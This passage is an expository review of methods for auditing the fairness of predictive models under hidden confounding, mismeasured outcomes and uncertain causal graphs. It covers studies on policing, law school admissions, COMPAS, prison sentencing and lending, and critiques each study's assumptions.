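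An analyst can sometimes choose a question for which some of the hidden confounding cancels. Huang, Beck and Antonelli (2024), in *Causal inference and racial bias in policing*, study whether New York police treat Black people differently depending on the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. They take the ratio of the risk of force for Black people in one kind of neighbourhood to the risk in another. An unrecorded factor that raises both risks by the same proportion cancels out of this ratio. They find that police treat Black people differently in mostly white neighbourhoods, and that this result holds even under large violations of their assumptions. However, they can't tell from this ratio whether police treat Black people worse than white people in the city as a whole.

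Huang and colleagues estimate that separately, which requires knowing the racial mix of the people officers encounter. Earlier work used census figures on who lives in each precinct. Huang and colleagues used anonymised phone data on where people spend their time, and the estimates changed drastically. When better data on a missing quantity exist, obtaining them can improve the estimates more than any choice of Γ.

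### Predictors built on the wrong causal model

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, measure how unfair a counterfactually fair predictor could be if hidden confounding has made its causal model wrong. In their model of law school students, race affects college grades and entrance exam scores, grades also affect exam scores, and the background factors behind grades and scores are independent. But a private tutor, for example, could raise both. They represent this possibility by letting the two background factors be correlated, with a correlation of p:

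1. Fit the model with independent background factors, and train a predictor that uses only those factors.
2. Fit the model again, assuming a correlation of p.
3. Use the second model to work out what each student's record would have been in the other group.
4. Give that record to the original predictor, and average the squared change in its predictions.

If p is zero, the predictions don't change. With more than two variables, a computer searches within a set limit for the combination of correlations that causes the most unfairness.

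For the law students, unfairness rose noticeably as p moved away from zero, slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and noticeably again near 1. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a small error in the form of the model caused the first rise and numerical instability caused the last. They found a similar pattern in a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, where they predicted health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation. In both datasets, the fair predictor was less unfair at every level of confounding than two ordinary predictors, one of which used race.

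That comparison is weaker than it sounds. Kilbertus and colleagues measured the ordinary predictors' unfairness by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, not by how much they would change if a student's race changed. By this measure, a predictor that gave everyone the same prediction would usually count as unfair, even though changing a person's race would never change it.

The method also keeps the protected attribute independent of the background factors, so it can't address the objection that law school applicants are a selected group. If all the effects are linear and the same for everyone, the correlation doesn't matter. Suppose belonging to group 1 adds 20 points to exam scores in total. Unobserved tutoring could bias an analyst's estimate of how many of those points come through better grades, but not the estimate of the total, which is all the predictor has to remove.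 The analysis therefore tests a narrower assumption than attribute unconfoundedness.

In *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) do allow hidden factors that are linked to the protected attribute. They study the direct, indirect and spurious effects that make up a disparity. Their limit, also written Γ, restricts how much learning the hidden factor could change the odds that a person belongs to a particular group. They first rewrite each effect, including nested quantities such as D(0, M(1)), as a combination of simpler quantities that each involve one change. They then find the largest and smallest values of each simpler quantity that the limit allows.

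They also use these ranges to train predictors that minimise errors while keeping the worst-case value of each effect below a threshold that the user chooses. The table gives the ranges for artificial data with a hidden confounder of the direct effect; zero is the ideal.

| Predictor | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
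| Fair if nothing is hidden | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement in the indirect effect comes from imposing any fairness constraint at all. Preparing for the worst case seems to reduce the direct effect, but the second predictor's direct effect had a standard deviation of 0.05 across five training runs, as large as the effect itself.

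Schröder and colleagues also used a national survey of American prisoners to predict drug offenders' prison sentences. The standard predictor gave non-white offenders much longer sentences than white offenders, while the worst-case predictor gave both groups similar sentences. The true effects in these data are unknown, so we can't tell whether the chosen Γ was large enough for the guarantee to hold.

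### When the recorded outcomes are wrong too

Hidden confounding is only one way in which the data can mislead an audit. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, examine three:

- **Proxy outcomes.** A firm that wants good employees trains its model on performance reviews, which may be biased.
- **Selection.** A bank knows about repayment only for the people to whom it lent.
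- **Other policies.** The same bank sets interest rates, and a higher rate makes a borrower more likely to default.

They reviewed 14 datasets that researchers commonly use to test fairness methods. Every one had at least one of these problems, and about 60 per cent had all three.

One software tool for sensitivity analysis needs data only on each person's group, outcome and prediction. The user draws a causal graph of the problem and sets a limit, such as at most 5 per cent of outcomes being wrong. The software then searches all the causal models that fit the data and the limit for the largest unfairness. One test used a predictor trained on the Adult income data to satisfy equalized odds. With up to 5 per cent of outcomes wrong and up to 5 per cent of the population missing, the true violation of equalized odds could be as large as the measure allows.

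This result is possible because the limits apply to the whole dataset. If women with high incomes made up only 4 per cent of the records, errors in 5 per cent could affect all of them, and the model's true positive rate for women could take almost any value. This is also a worst case, and real errors are unlikely to be so concentrated in one group.

Demographic parity was the most robust measure across the datasets, as expected, since it doesn't use the outcome. Equalized odds was less robust, and predictive parity was the most fragile. Robustness is a weak reason to prefer demographic parity, though, because an auditor can measure it reliably but it doesn't measure whether creditworthy people get loans.

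Fawkes and colleagues also show that an assumption can easily make a range misleadingly narrow. Their data on Florida defendants record only reported reoffending, which misses undetected crimes. When they assumed that these errors depend only on a defendant's group and true behaviour, the range for the false negative rate shrank to a single number. The assumption is hard to believe, since police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. They recommend first running the analysis with as few assumptions as possible, to show how much of the precision comes from the assumptions added later.

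### When nobody knows the causal graph

All these methods start from a causal graph, and analysts often disagree about which graph is right. Two recent studies try to learn the graph from data. Both use records of the Florida defendants scored by COMPAS but reach very different conclusions about race.

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, audited the COMPAS score. They inferred a causal graph from patterns of dependence in the data, using an algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, and then used their own knowledge to rule out implausible arrows. They sampled thousands of models consistent with both the graph and the data, and reported the range that contained 95 per cent of the resulting values for counterfactual fairness.

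Their graph has no causal path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects of race are exactly zero and the score counts as counterfactually fair. They put the spurious effect between 23 and 28 percentage points. This range is the raw gap of 25 points in how often African-American and other defendants get a high score, with a margin of error. For age, where the graph contains causal paths, the spurious effect could be anything from −26 to +32 points.

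In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) trained their own models to predict reoffending from the same kind of records, without using race. They ran a different graph-learning algorithm on 100 resampled versions of the data and kept every graph it allowed. This gave 352 graphs when race, age and sex had to come before all other variables. They then counted how many predictions would change under each graph. Among white defendants whom one type of model predicted would not reoffend, 25 to 29 per cent would have got the opposite prediction had they been African-American.

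The studies audit different predictors, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but they probably disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about hidden variables. Rho and colleagues allow hidden common causes, such as where a defendant lives, to explain why race and prior convictions are related. Valério and colleagues assume there are no hidden variables, so they have to treat a link between race and prior convictions as an effect of race. The data can't show which assumption is right, and averaging over hundreds of graphs doesn't help if they all share the same mistake.

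The narrow ranges can therefore give false confidence. In an experiment on artificial data, Valério and colleagues estimated that changing the protected attribute would reverse 58 per cent of one model's negative predictions. When they forbade a single arrow, from the attribute to one of the features, the estimate fell to 0.4 per cent, with a range of only 0 to 7 per cent. The range from Rho and colleagues has a further weakness because it leaves out the most extreme 5 per cent of the sampled models. How often a model is sampled depends partly on the researchers' starting assumptions, which no amount of data would correct.

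### Audit rules that use the whole range

Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose a rule regulators can use to decide from a range of estimates whether a lender passes. The lender must publish its causal graph in advance and mark each path as permitted or forbidden. The auditor estimates the "causal harm rate", the share of people whose decision would change if the protected attribute changed along the forbidden paths only. The auditor then repeats the estimate with an artificial hidden confounder added at several strengths, and publishes all the results. The lender fails if the lower end of the range stays above 5 per cent at every strength.

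The main test of the rule used 10,000 invented credit applicants, with totals matched to figures from the Palestine Monetary Authority. With direct discrimination by gender built into the decisions, the estimated harm rate was 43 per cent. Even with the strongest confounder tested, the lower bound was about 21 per cent, so the lender would fail. But when the arrow from gender to the decision was left out of the graph, the estimate dropped to 1.2 per cent and the same lender would pass.

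A lender that publishes its causal graph in advance can still choose a convenient one, and varying the strength of a confounder won't reveal an arrow missing from it. To address this, an auditor could repeat the analysis with graphs proposed by the lender's critics.

The rule also puts the burden of proof on the regulator. Suppose the harm rate could be from 2 to 30 per cent. The lender passes because the lower end is below 5 per cent, although the records are also consistent with serious discrimination. If the rule used the upper end instead, the lender would have to show that its harm rate is low, and many fair lenders would fail because of gaps in their records. The stricter rule would at least give lenders a reason to record more of what their officers know.
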